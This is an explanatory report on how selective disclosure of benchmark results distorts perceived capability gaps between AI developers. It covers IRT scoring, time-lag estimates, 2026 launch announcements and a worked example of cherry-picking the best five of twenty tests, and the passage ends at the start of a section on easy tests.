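# How Selective Benchmark Disclosure Distorts Perceived Capability Gaps Between AI Developers

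## What a capability gap is and how benchmarks measure it

A capability gap is the difference in ability between two AI models or two developers. Companies usually publish test results when they release a model, and reporters, investors and officials use those results to judge the gaps between rival developers, often stating them in months. The size of a gap depends heavily on the tests used. In a single evaluation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body that tests AI models, reported that one model was two months behind its strongest rivals on one set of tests and eight months behind on another. Both figures can follow from correct arithmetic. To show how, this section explains what a test score is, what it implies about ability, and how a difference in ability is converted into months.

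### Benchmarks and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA-Diamond, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong. SWE-Bench Verified consists of several hundred real problems from public software projects. The model changes the code to fix each problem and is scored on whether the changed code passes the relevant tests. OTIS-AIME 2025 has only 30 advanced high school mathematics problems, so in a single run one answer moves the score by more than three percentage points.

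Developers run benchmarks on their own models and publish the scores. Independent testers, such as the research group Epoch AI, run some benchmarks themselves and collect other people's results on the rest. Governments have also begun testing models, and the United States does so through CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains how CAISI tested a Chinese company's model against American ones. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, so CAISI ran it on its own cloud servers. It accessed the American models through online services. For tasks with many steps, a program called a harness let each model use tools and try again, up to a fixed limit on text. Scoring differed from test to test. On GPQA-Diamond, CAISI counted right answers. On PortBench, CAISI's non-public test in which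 models rewrite a program in another programming language, it measured the share of hidden test cases that the new program passed. On FrontierScience, a second AI model graded short answers. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to rule out mistakes in the set-up. Other testers may do any of this differently. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

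Even a carefully produced score can be used to estimate two different things. NIST's February 2026 report on statistical models for AI evaluation distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Most people who quote a score want to know the generalized accuracy, but it is more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample. Two models can therefore differ significantly on GPQA-Diamond without enough evidence to establish that they differ on similar questions in general.

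### Points, odds and months

The simplest way to state a gap is to subtract one score from the other. If one model solves 94% of the tasks and another 80%, the gap is 14 percentage points.

A gap can also be a ratio of odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves 80% of the tasks has odds of 4 to 1, and one that solves 94% has odds of about 16 to 1. The better model's odds are about four times as high.

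Most headlines report the capability gap as a time lag, which is the age of the rival model that performs equally well. If one company's model today matches a model that a competitor released last spring, the company is behind by the time since that release.

An invented example shows how these measures can give different results. A leading developer releases Leader 1 in January and Leader 2 in July. Another company releases Rival in October. All three models take an easy test and a hard one.

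| Model | Release | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 1 | January | 80% | 20% |
| Leader 2 | July | 94% | 50% |
| Rival | October | 80% | 20% |

Rival trails Leader 2 by 14 points on the easy test and by 30 on the hard one, so the gap in points is about twice as large on the hard test. The gap in odds is the same on both, with Leader 2's odds about four times Rival's (16 to 1 against 4 to 1 on the easy test, and 1 to 1 against 1 to 4 on the hard one). Rival also lags by nine months on both tests, because it performs exactly like Leader 1, which was nine months old when Rival appeared.

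If Leader 1 had come out a year earlier and nothing else had changed, every score and every gap in points or odds would be the same, but Rival would be 21 months behind. A lag converts a difference in performance into time, using the leader's rate of progress. The same difference is therefore a longer lag when the leader is improving slowly than when it is improving quickly.

That speed has changed. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the highest score on the index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared. The pace among models without such reasoning was 6 points a year. A 7-point gap therefore equals six months of progress at the faster pace and fourteen months at the slower one.

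A lag in months also depends on how it is counted. Rival appeared nine months after the model it equals but three months after Leader 2 passed that level, and either number could be called the lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated three lags for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Its provisional index score lay between those of two OpenAI models. The lag was 5.3 months counting from the weaker one, 4.4 months counting from the stronger one, and 6.1 months using trend lines through each country's leading models. Epoch AI's later score for Kimi K3 was almost two points higher but fell between the same two models, so the first two figures still hold.

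Statistical tolerance matters about as much, so a lag is hard to compare with others without knowing the rule used to calculate it. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available, looked back for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better, and counted the days between. The average lag was four months. This standard was lenient, because the open-weight model needed to come out ahead in only 5% of the estimates Epoch made by resampling the benchmark results. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the average rose to six months. The gap was 8 index points throughout, and dividing that by the yearly pace of 14 points gives a lag of roughly seven months.

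### Ability as something estimated

A benchmark score depends on both the model's ability and the difficulty of the questions. People want to know the ability, which statisticians call latent because nobody can observe it directly. It has to be inferred from scores, as an examiner infers a student's command of algebra from an exam.

Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational and psychological testing, estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together from right and wrong answers. CAISI uses its simplest form:

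p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a given model solves a given task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ (sigma), defined as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) with e ≈ 2.718, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, x is zero and the model has an even chance of solving the task. That chance rises toward 1 as ability increases above difficulty and falls toward 0 as ability decreases below it.

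The invented models fit this formula if all tasks within a test are equally hard. If the easy tasks have a difficulty of 0 and Rival has an ability of 1.39, Rival's chance of solving an easy task is 1/(1 + e^(−1.39)) = 1/1.25, or 80%. The other scores in the table follow if Leader 2's ability and the hard tasks' difficulty are both 2.77.

The formula also explains why the odds ratio agreed across the two tests when the difference in points did not. It can be rearranged to give the odds of success as e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves e raised to the difference in ability. If the formula holds, the odds ratio depends only on the two models, while the difference in points also depends on the questions.

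In practice, evaluators work backward from models' answers to their abilities. CAISI records how each model performs on each task, then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. For GLM-5.2, the data covered 35 models and 15 benchmarks. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change the probability of any correct answer, so only the differences between these numbers are meaningful, and a published scale needs fixed points. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two.

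CAISI rescales θ to resemble Elo ratings, the chess system in which a difference in rating corresponds to odds of winning. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. One unit of θ multiplies the odds by e, so a tenfold increase takes 2.30 units (the natural logarithm of 10), and one unit equals 400/2.30, or about 174 points. Leader 2's 1.39-unit lead over Rival is therefore about 240 points. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance, and a model 800 points above it has odds of 100 to 1, or 99%.

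In its spring 2026 evaluation, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 999, a difference that corresponds to about 4.5 times the odds of solving any one task. But GPT-5.5 led by only 2 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified (81% against 79%) and by 18 on PortBench (78% against 60%), which correspond to odds ratios of about 1.1 and 2.4. These ratios are lower partly because each benchmark total combines tasks that both models solve with tasks that neither can. The rest of the discrepancy probably arises because one number can't fully describe a model.

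One such limit is that the simplest formula assumes that all questions separate strong models from weak ones equally well. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested that assumption on eight benchmarks, counting safe responses instead of correct answers, and rejected it on all eight. Within each benchmark, some questions separated models about ten times as sharply as others. The usual remedy is to add a second number for each question, a slope a, so that p = σ(a(θ − δ)). Epoch AI fits one slope to each benchmark instead. It rates the tests WeirdML and ARC-AGI as equally difficult, but because their slopes differ, a model that climbs from 140 to 150 on Epoch's index should gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

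The formula also determines how much each answer counts. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) argues for the version with slopes, pointing out that plain accuracy treats all questions alike. The simplest formula also gives two models the same ability if they take the same equally weighted questions and get the same number right, whichever questions those were. With slopes, a right answer counts for more on a question that sharply separates stronger models from weaker ones. CAISI kept the simpler version because it was simple and predicted results well, which is a defensible tradeoff when the aim is one overall comparison.

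*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that even the version with slopes assumes a common ordering, in which a model with higher ability has the better chance on every question. Developers specialise, so this assumption cannot be quite right. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a single scale to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, while acknowledging that one number cannot capture everything a model can do. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The single scale still predicted most well-covered benchmarks fairly well, so it is a useful summary. But it is an average over the tests that went into it, so a different selection of tests can change a model's estimated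 ability, which rival it matches, and therefore the gap in months.

### Models and the developers behind them

Outsiders can test only the models that a developer lets them use, but claims about a race between companies or countries concern the developers, who may have stronger models they have not released. Epoch AI says its four-month figure may be too low, partly because leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

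Two models from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies. In July 2026 CAISI tested Claude Opus 4.8, which was generally available, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. On PortBench, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and Mythos Preview 80%, so GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind Anthropic's public model and 38 behind its restricted one. On GPQA-Diamond, the choice of Anthropic model hardly affected the gap, because all three models scored between 91% and 93%.

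A stronger hidden model widens the gap in points and in odds, but it need not change the time lag. The lag depends on when the leader reached the rival's present level, not on how far the leader has gone since. Therefore, scaling01 found that including Mythos Preview made no difference to Kimi K3's lag of four to five months, but a large difference to the forward-looking gap, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. From the trend for Chinese models, scaling01 expected them to reach Mythos Preview's level 11 months after its launch, though this estimate depends on extrapolating the trend and on an index score for Mythos Preview converted from Anthropic's own version of the scale.

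One developer's lag behind another can be longer than the gap between their release dates, because developers can use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had access to a Mythos Preview model from February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch on April 7, though possibly not to the same version. Comparing dates of first internal use would be fairer, but outsiders rarely know those dates for any developer, American or Chinese. A released model's results show the minimum its developer can do. The gap between two developers may therefore be wider or narrower than the gap between their public models, depending on what each has not released.

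## What developers publish and what they leave out

Developers decide which models to release and which of their results to publish. Hundreds of benchmarks exist, but a launch announcement has room for only a few, so every developer leaves most of them out. Some omissions don't affect a reader's estimate of a capability gap, while others change it a great deal.

### What counts as selective disclosure

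Selective disclosure means publishing some test results and leaving out others that would change a reader's conclusion about how far apart two models are. The missing results may be ones the developer already has or ones it could get at reasonable cost.

Suppose a developer's model beats a rival by 2 points on each of three tests and trails it by 10 points on each of three others. If the developer publishes only the first three results, readers see an average lead of 2 points, although the model trails by an average of 4 points across all six. This is selective disclosure rather than fabrication, because every published score is correct and fabrication means publishing a score the model never achieved. Outsiders can expose fabrication by rerunning the published tests, but they can't detect selection that way. For example, CAISI reproduced two of the scores that Z.ai had published for GLM-5.2,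 which supported those two scores but provided no information about the domains Z.ai had left unreported.

A developer may also build a model for one kind of work and report only tests of that work. This is honest as long as the developer's claims are limited to that work too. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the two as the most advanced models "for coding and knowledge work". Tests of coding and office tasks could in principle support that claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from the same month, introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", a claim so broad that it needs results from every major domain.

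Dropping a saturated test is usually harmless because the missing score would have shown almost nothing about the gap between developers. In CAISI's results, for example, GPQA-Diamond barely separated GLM-5.2 from two Anthropic models of very different strength. When a model is the first to reach a test's ceiling, its score can still separate it from weaker models, but will stop doing so as rivals catch up. OpenAI led its GPT-6 Astra announcement with scores of this kind: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench.

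A flaw in the test is a harder reason to judge, since nearly every benchmark has some bad questions that a developer can point to. The excuse is more credible if the developer states it and also drops the test when its own model is winning. Developers do not seem quick to drop tests on these grounds. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had answers that conflicted with published research. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) found that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the test in launch announcements came after the criticism. Developers therefore kept citing the test, but this does not prove that they ignored the problem, because the test was new and its use was growing anyway.

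### What a developer can select

The most obvious choice developers make is which benchmarks to report, and they can widen it by creating their own. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used on its own models. OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026), a paper that introduces a cheap daily test of AI models, gives the example of BioMysteryBench, which Anthropic built and then featured at the launch of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also cited other companies' tests at that launch, including a coding test by Cognition and a finance test by Hebbia. Rivals are less likely to have published scores on a home-made or commissioned test, even if the test is good, so readers often have to accept a comparison that only one side has made.

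Developers also choose which rivals to include in their comparisons. The software vendor Vellum noted that Anthropic's September table for Claude Fable 5.1 gave Humanity's Last Exam scores for three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing a model with its predecessors measures the developer's progress but not the gap between that developer and others.

Developers also choose which version or subset of a benchmark to report and how to score it. Anthropic cited Cognition's FrontierCode at the launch of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI cited FrontierCode 2.0 in November, so their scores are not directly comparable. Sometimes a developer changes versions to make a test fairer. OpenAI worried that GPT-6 Astra might have been trained on old software vulnerabilities, so it built a new edition of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. It also used SRE-Bench,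 whose makers wrote the software for the test and kept the source code private. Astra completed 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, against 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published both scores for each model, but a less careful developer might have compared its own four-attempt score with a rival's single-attempt score. The model tested can also differ from the one released, as when Meta entered an experimental chat version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard and released a different one.

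Developers can also leave out whole domains. Baack and colleagues found no benchmarks for bias, potential harm or other safety problems in the 2025 announcements, whether the developers were American, European or Chinese. Developers usually put those results in a model card (also called a system card), a longer technical document that fewer people read. Labels can hide a missing domain. LiveCodeBench is a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes filed it under reasoning, and xAI once filed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader looking for evidence of general reasoning could therefore find a second coding score labelled as reasoning.

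Placement has a milder effect than omission. The GPT-6 Astra announcement opened with the three near-perfect scores, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, highlighted three rows in OpenAI's own tables where the model did worse. On the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2 and came fourth of five, behind three Anthropic models, the best at 65.7. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, it scored 57.2% and came last of four. On an index of coding agents, it came third of five, 1.1 points behind the leader. OpenAI disclosed these results, so they pass the omission test. They are hard to reconcile with the claim that Astra is the most intelligent model in the world, but readers could check that claim because OpenAI published them.

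### How little the published results overlap

Selective reporting is harder to see when developers report different tests. Baack and colleagues measured how much developers' choices differ by reading the main launch announcement for each of 139 models released in 2025 and recording every benchmark it mentioned. The models came from 11 developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and the Allen Institute for AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI from the United States and Europe. Of the 139 announcements, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark.

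Developers used 231 different benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. Among the benchmarks that Western developers used, 70.3% had only one Western user, and among those that Chinese developers used, 64.7% had only one Chinese user. Both shares can exceed the overall 63.2% because a benchmark used by one Western and one Chinese developer counts as single-user within each group but as shared in the combined total.

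Baack and colleagues ranked benchmarks by the geometric mean of the number of developers and the number of releases that reported them, so that a company with dozens of releases could not put its preferred benchmarks at the top. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranked first, followed by GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. AIME 2025 appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, the tenth most frequent benchmark in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Rankings also differed by region. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western developers and eighth among Chinese developers, while LiveCodeBench ranked sixth among Western developers and first among Chinese developers.

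Developers do report different benchmarks, but comparing their models is less difficult than these numbers make it look. The count gives an obscure benchmark the same weight as AIME 2025. If two developers shared six major tests and each added twenty of its own, 40 of the 46 benchmarks, or 87%, would be reported by only one developer, yet readers could still compare the two on the six they share. Some of the variety is also unavoidable. The sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, which need their own tests, and 28.1% of the benchmarks were published during 2025, so developers could not have used them for models released earlier.

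The study has other limits. It covers one year, so it cannot show whether overlap is growing or shrinking. It leaves out model cards and research papers, where developers often report more. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories and the others reviewed the choices, which affects the findings about labels but not the counts. The catalogue also omits tests that developers ran without publishing the results.

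*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider record, using a public tool that gathers results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers. At the time of writing, the tool held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. It classifies each score at five levels: the family of related benchmarks, any composite that includes the test, the benchmark itself, the part of the benchmark used, and the scoring rule. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as Artificial Analysis reported it. The tool also shows whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports agree.

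Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, though that party was often an independent tester. This matters because outsiders can detect selective disclosure only when someone other than the developer has run the omitted test. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks (in which a model carries out a task in many steps), 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. Checks were therefore scarcest on agentic tests, which are becoming more prominent in launch announcements.

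Most scores also came without the information needed to repeat them. Reuel and colleagues required only the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, and the maximum answer length, plus the software and limits for agentic tests. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. The tool counts a setting as missing whether the tester withheld it or the software failed to capture it, so these percentages don't measure how often testers withheld information.

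When different organisations reported the same measure, their scores often disagreed. In 94 of 181 such groups of scores (51.9%), the difference was more than 5%. That threshold doesn't account for chance, and a difference of two answers on a 30-question test is enough to cross it. Even so, a reader who combines scores from two developers' separate announcements can't assume that both ran the same test in the same way.

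### Two launches in November 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Press reports presented both as record-setting. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported new high scores on various third-party benchmarks, and OpenAI also announced new highs.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with what the model accomplished in pre-release testing. It settled two open questions about black holes, designed three working electronic devices, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The opening also mentions progress on robotics evaluations but does not name them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* opens with claims of better results from less output, at lower cost. Newsroom America's summary of that announcement, *OpenAI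 Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), names six benchmarks.

| Benchmark in the OpenAI summary | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | Astra 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 above Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | New high for Astra, 9 points above GPT-6 Astra |
| Vals Science Index | New high for Astra |
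| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | Sol within 0.5 points of Astra |
| LifeVal | Sol above GPT-6 Astra |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 (legal work) | New high for Astra |

A reader who sees only the opening of Anthropic's launch announcement and this summary of OpenAI's will find no benchmark reported by both companies. This doesn't cover the detailed evaluation sections further down both announcements. The only direct comparison they will see is on Agents' Last Exam, and it comes from OpenAI.

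OpenAI noted that Fable 5.2's result leaves out nine tasks in which Anthropic's safeguards handed requests to a weaker fallback model. Counting those tasks as failures could only have lowered Fable 5.2's score and widened Astra's lead, so OpenAI did not use the harshest rule available. It also said that Astra did the work at 5% of Fable 5.2's cost. Both models have the same list price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). The difference in cost must therefore come mostly from how much text each model used and from discounts on repeated input, which both depend on how the tester set up the run.

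The other five rows give even less information about the gap. A 9-point gain over GPT-6 Astra measures OpenAI's progress since September. A new high implies a lead over every other model on the same leaderboard but doesn't show how large the lead is. Two solved problems about black holes can't be converted into points on any of these tests.

Independent testers gave Fable 5.2 and Astra the same tasks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 first overall and Astra second. Fable 5.2 also led on factual knowledge, on a hard set of physics problems and on a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam. Astra led on Terminal-Bench-Science, on building interactive 3D scenes (1318 against 1271) and on robotics (79 against 75). Each company could have truthfully listed three tests on which its own model came first.

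Other testers found weaknesses that the two launches did not reveal. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, ranging from chip design to law, but called it bad at software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including these two, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

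Both companies published more information in their system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on launch day, has separate sections on biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The Fable 5.2 system card covers biological threats and cybersecurity and includes a capabilities report by the outside evaluator METR. The commentator Mowshowitz reviewed the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) two days after the launch. A result missing from an announcement may therefore still be public. Whether it counts as left out depends on whether one considers the whole record or only the part most people read.

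### Hard cases

The definition includes results a developer could have obtained but didn't, because otherwise a developer could avoid bad results by not running the test. The test must be available to the developer, affordable, and relevant to what the developer claims. MMMU, a test that involves images, ranked second among Western developers in 2025 and thirtieth among Chinese ones, but it can't be run on a text-only model, so its absence from such a model's announcement doesn't count as an omission. It becomes relevant if the developer claims parity with a rival that handles images.

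Cost partly excuses leaving out benchmark results. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite $40,000 for one run of nine models on nine benchmarks, and $26,000 for testing GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at its most efficient setting. They also cite an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models grows 3- to 18-fold a year. Such costs can keep a university group or a small company from running benchmarks, but they are a weak excuse for a developer that can afford to train a leading model.

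In the second case, a developer keeps its model out of an outside test. This hardly matters for an open-weight model, since outsiders can run the test themselves, but for a closed model the reason for the missing score is important. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what happened with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic required that it retain the data sent to the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because it did not want to hand over its private questions. It offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing them over.

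Here the tester refused because of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic might have made an exception, so the result was arguably obtainable. Still, nobody had a score to suppress, and the foundation had made the reason public. This looks like a missing result rather than selective disclosure, provided that Anthropic didn't claim to lead in abstract reasoning. Readers would be wrong to infer either a low or a high score from the blank.

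In the third case, a developer publishes a lower score than outsiders measure, which can happen when it applies a stricter scoring rule. Vellum reports that, on a computer-use test in the Fable 5.1 announcement, Anthropic gave its own models zero wherever their safeguards intervened, and Fable 5.1 scored 41.7%. A tester who skipped those tasks, or let a fallback model answer them, could well get a higher score. Such rules made a large difference for Claude Fable 5, which stayed at or near the top of outside rankings when a fallback model answered the prompts it refused, but fell significantly when testers counted refusals as failures.

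A low score published with its rule is not selective disclosure, because the developer has left nothing out. The definition does cover a developer that publishes only its weakest results, since this also distorts the gap by making the developer look closer to those behind it and further from those ahead.

### Why an omission does not prove intent

This report defines selective disclosure by its effect on the reader, so it includes cases where a developer misleads unintentionally. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, citing Baack and colleagues among others, make the stronger claim that developers publish the tests on which their models do well and leave poorer results undisclosed. This is plausible, and developers have an obvious commercial reason to do it. But a catalogue of published results can show only that developers differ in which results they publish, not that they saw worse scores and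 withheld them.

A developer may leave a rival's score out of a table because no comparable score is public. That is the most likely reason Anthropic's table for Humanity's Last Exam has no score for GPT-5.6 Sol, although leaving out a major rival looks convenient. When OpenAI published its own table for GPT-6 Astra, it gave with-tools scores for Astra and three Anthropic models but left the entry blank for Sol, its own earlier model. Anthropic could perhaps have tested Sol itself, but readers would then have had to trust its handling of a competitor's model.

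Missing results are also normal. The Evaluation Cards corpus covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, but it has results for only 49,865 of the roughly 3.7 million possible pairs, or 1.4%. Many of the other pairs would make no sense, such as a text model on an audio test. With so many results missing, anyone who wants to accuse a developer of selective reporting can find a gap that looks suspicious.

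An omitted test result is evidence of intent only if deliberate selection would make the omission more likely than innocent explanations would. Suspicion is reasonable when a developer reported a test for its last model but drops it for the next without giving a reason, the test still separates leading models, rivals still report it, and an outsider then finds that the new model does badly on it. A single case like this might still be a coincidence, but that would be harder to believe if the same developer repeatedly left out tests on which its models did badly.

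Outsiders seldom see the internal records that could show whether a developer chose which results to publish after seeing the scores. The other direct evidence would be a list of tests that the developer committed to reporting before it knew the scores. Reuel and colleagues included a field for such plans in their schema, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, perhaps partly because the field is new.

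## How choosing among tests changes the apparent gap

Whatever a developer's reasons for publishing some results and not others, outsiders can calculate how far that choice could move a capability gap.

### Publishing the best five of twenty

Suppose that model B trails model A by an average of 5 points across benchmarks, and that the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 points. B would then outscore A on about four out of 20 benchmarks.

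B's developer runs 20 benchmarks, ranks them by how well B does relative to A, and publishes the top five. Statistical tables list the average values of the highest, second-highest and so on among 20 random draws from a standard normal distribution. Multiplying each value by 6 converts it to points above B's average result against A, and subtracting 5 gives B's expected result against A on that benchmark.

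| Rank among the 20 results | Standard deviations above average | Points above average | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.87 | 11.2 | +6.2 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 8.4 | +3.4 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 6.8 | +1.8 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Average of the five | 1.21 | 7.3 | +2.3 |

Readers therefore see B leading by about 2 points when it trails by 5. The announcement would typically show four wins and one narrow loss, and readers may even take the loss as a sign of candor.

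The expected published difference is −g + c × s, where g is the true gap, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and c is a selection factor that depends on how many results the developer has and how many it publishes. If the developer publishes the best five of 20 results, c is 1.21.

| Published results | s = 3 | s = 6 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Best 10 of 20 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +2.7 |
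| Best 5 of 20 | −1.4 | +2.3 | +7.1 |
| Best 3 of 20 | −0.6 | +3.8 | +9.7 |

With a standard deviation of 6 points, B's developer can publish the best half of its results and still appear almost level with A. If A beat B by exactly 5 points on every test, choosing among tests would not change the gap. Publishing the best five of 20 results puts B ahead once the standard deviation exceeds about 4.1 points. A larger pool of tests also helps B. With a standard deviation of 6, the best five of 10 would show B 0.6 points behind, and the best five of 40 would show it about 4.5 points ahead.

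A's developer can do the same. If it publishes its own best five of the same 20 tests, readers see A ahead by 12.3 points. The gaps reported in two announcements about the same pair of models could then differ by more than 14 points, even if every score is accurate.

Readers' expectations limit the effect. If B's developer has to report three particular tests because everyone else does, and can choose only two more from the remaining 17, B's expected result is a deficit of 1.3 points. Similarity among the tests also limits the effect. Suppose the 20 tests fall into four groups of five, and the gap between B and A is the same on every test within a group. The developer then has only four different results to choose from, and publishing the best group gives B an expected lead of 1.2 points instead of 2.3.

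A standard deviation of 6 points is realistic. Chan's July 2024 article *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* quotes the scores Anthropic published for Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4 on four tests. Opus led by 0.4 points on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), 7.2 on MATH, 14.8 on GPQA and 17.9 on HumanEval, a coding test. The standard deviation of these leads is about 8 points, although the sample is small and Anthropic chose which results to publish.

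The same announcement shows that the choice of rival model can matter as much as the choice of tests. Anthropic compared Opus with the original GPT-4, using scores OpenAI had published in March 2023. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo, the newer version then in use, beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with results for both. Chan did not think readers had been badly misled, though, because Opus still seemed slightly better than any GPT-4 model in everyday use.

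### An experiment with forecasting methods

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the selection of datasets can improve a forecasting method's apparent performance. Time series forecasting means predicting the next values in a sequence, such as monthly sales. They ran 13 methods, seven classical and six based on deep learning, on more than a dozen standard datasets and ranked them by percentage error. For each method, they then looked for the small set of datasets that made it look best.

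Six of the 13 methods (46%) could rank first if four datasets were chosen to favor them, and 77% could rank in the top three. With three datasets, the shares were 54% and 92%. Papers in the field typically report three to six datasets. Reporting six instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three.

The methods with the most uneven results gained most from selection, as the formula predicts. Two deep learning methods, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. A favourable choice of datasets could put Informer first on as many as five and TCN first on as many as six. ETS, a classical method, had one of the two best median ranks and varied much less.

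These percentages show what a determined researcher could do, and Roque and colleagues did not measure how often anyone does it. It is also uncertain whether the forecasting results apply to language models. Leading language models may be more alike than a 1990s-style neural network and a simple statistical rule, which would leave less room for selection. But their developers can choose from far more than a dozen benchmarks.

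*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) gives an extreme example of choosing among tests, using a deliberately bad method that deletes the first quarter of every time series and compares what is left. The method beat the standard one on all 20 hand-picked datasets, but a test on the whole archive confirmed that it was a poor idea. The paper adds that outsiders have essentially no way of knowing whether a researcher chose a subset before computing any results or afterwards.

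### How easy tests shrink a gap

A developer can also make a gap look small by choosing tests that are easy for both models, even if its own model wins none of them.

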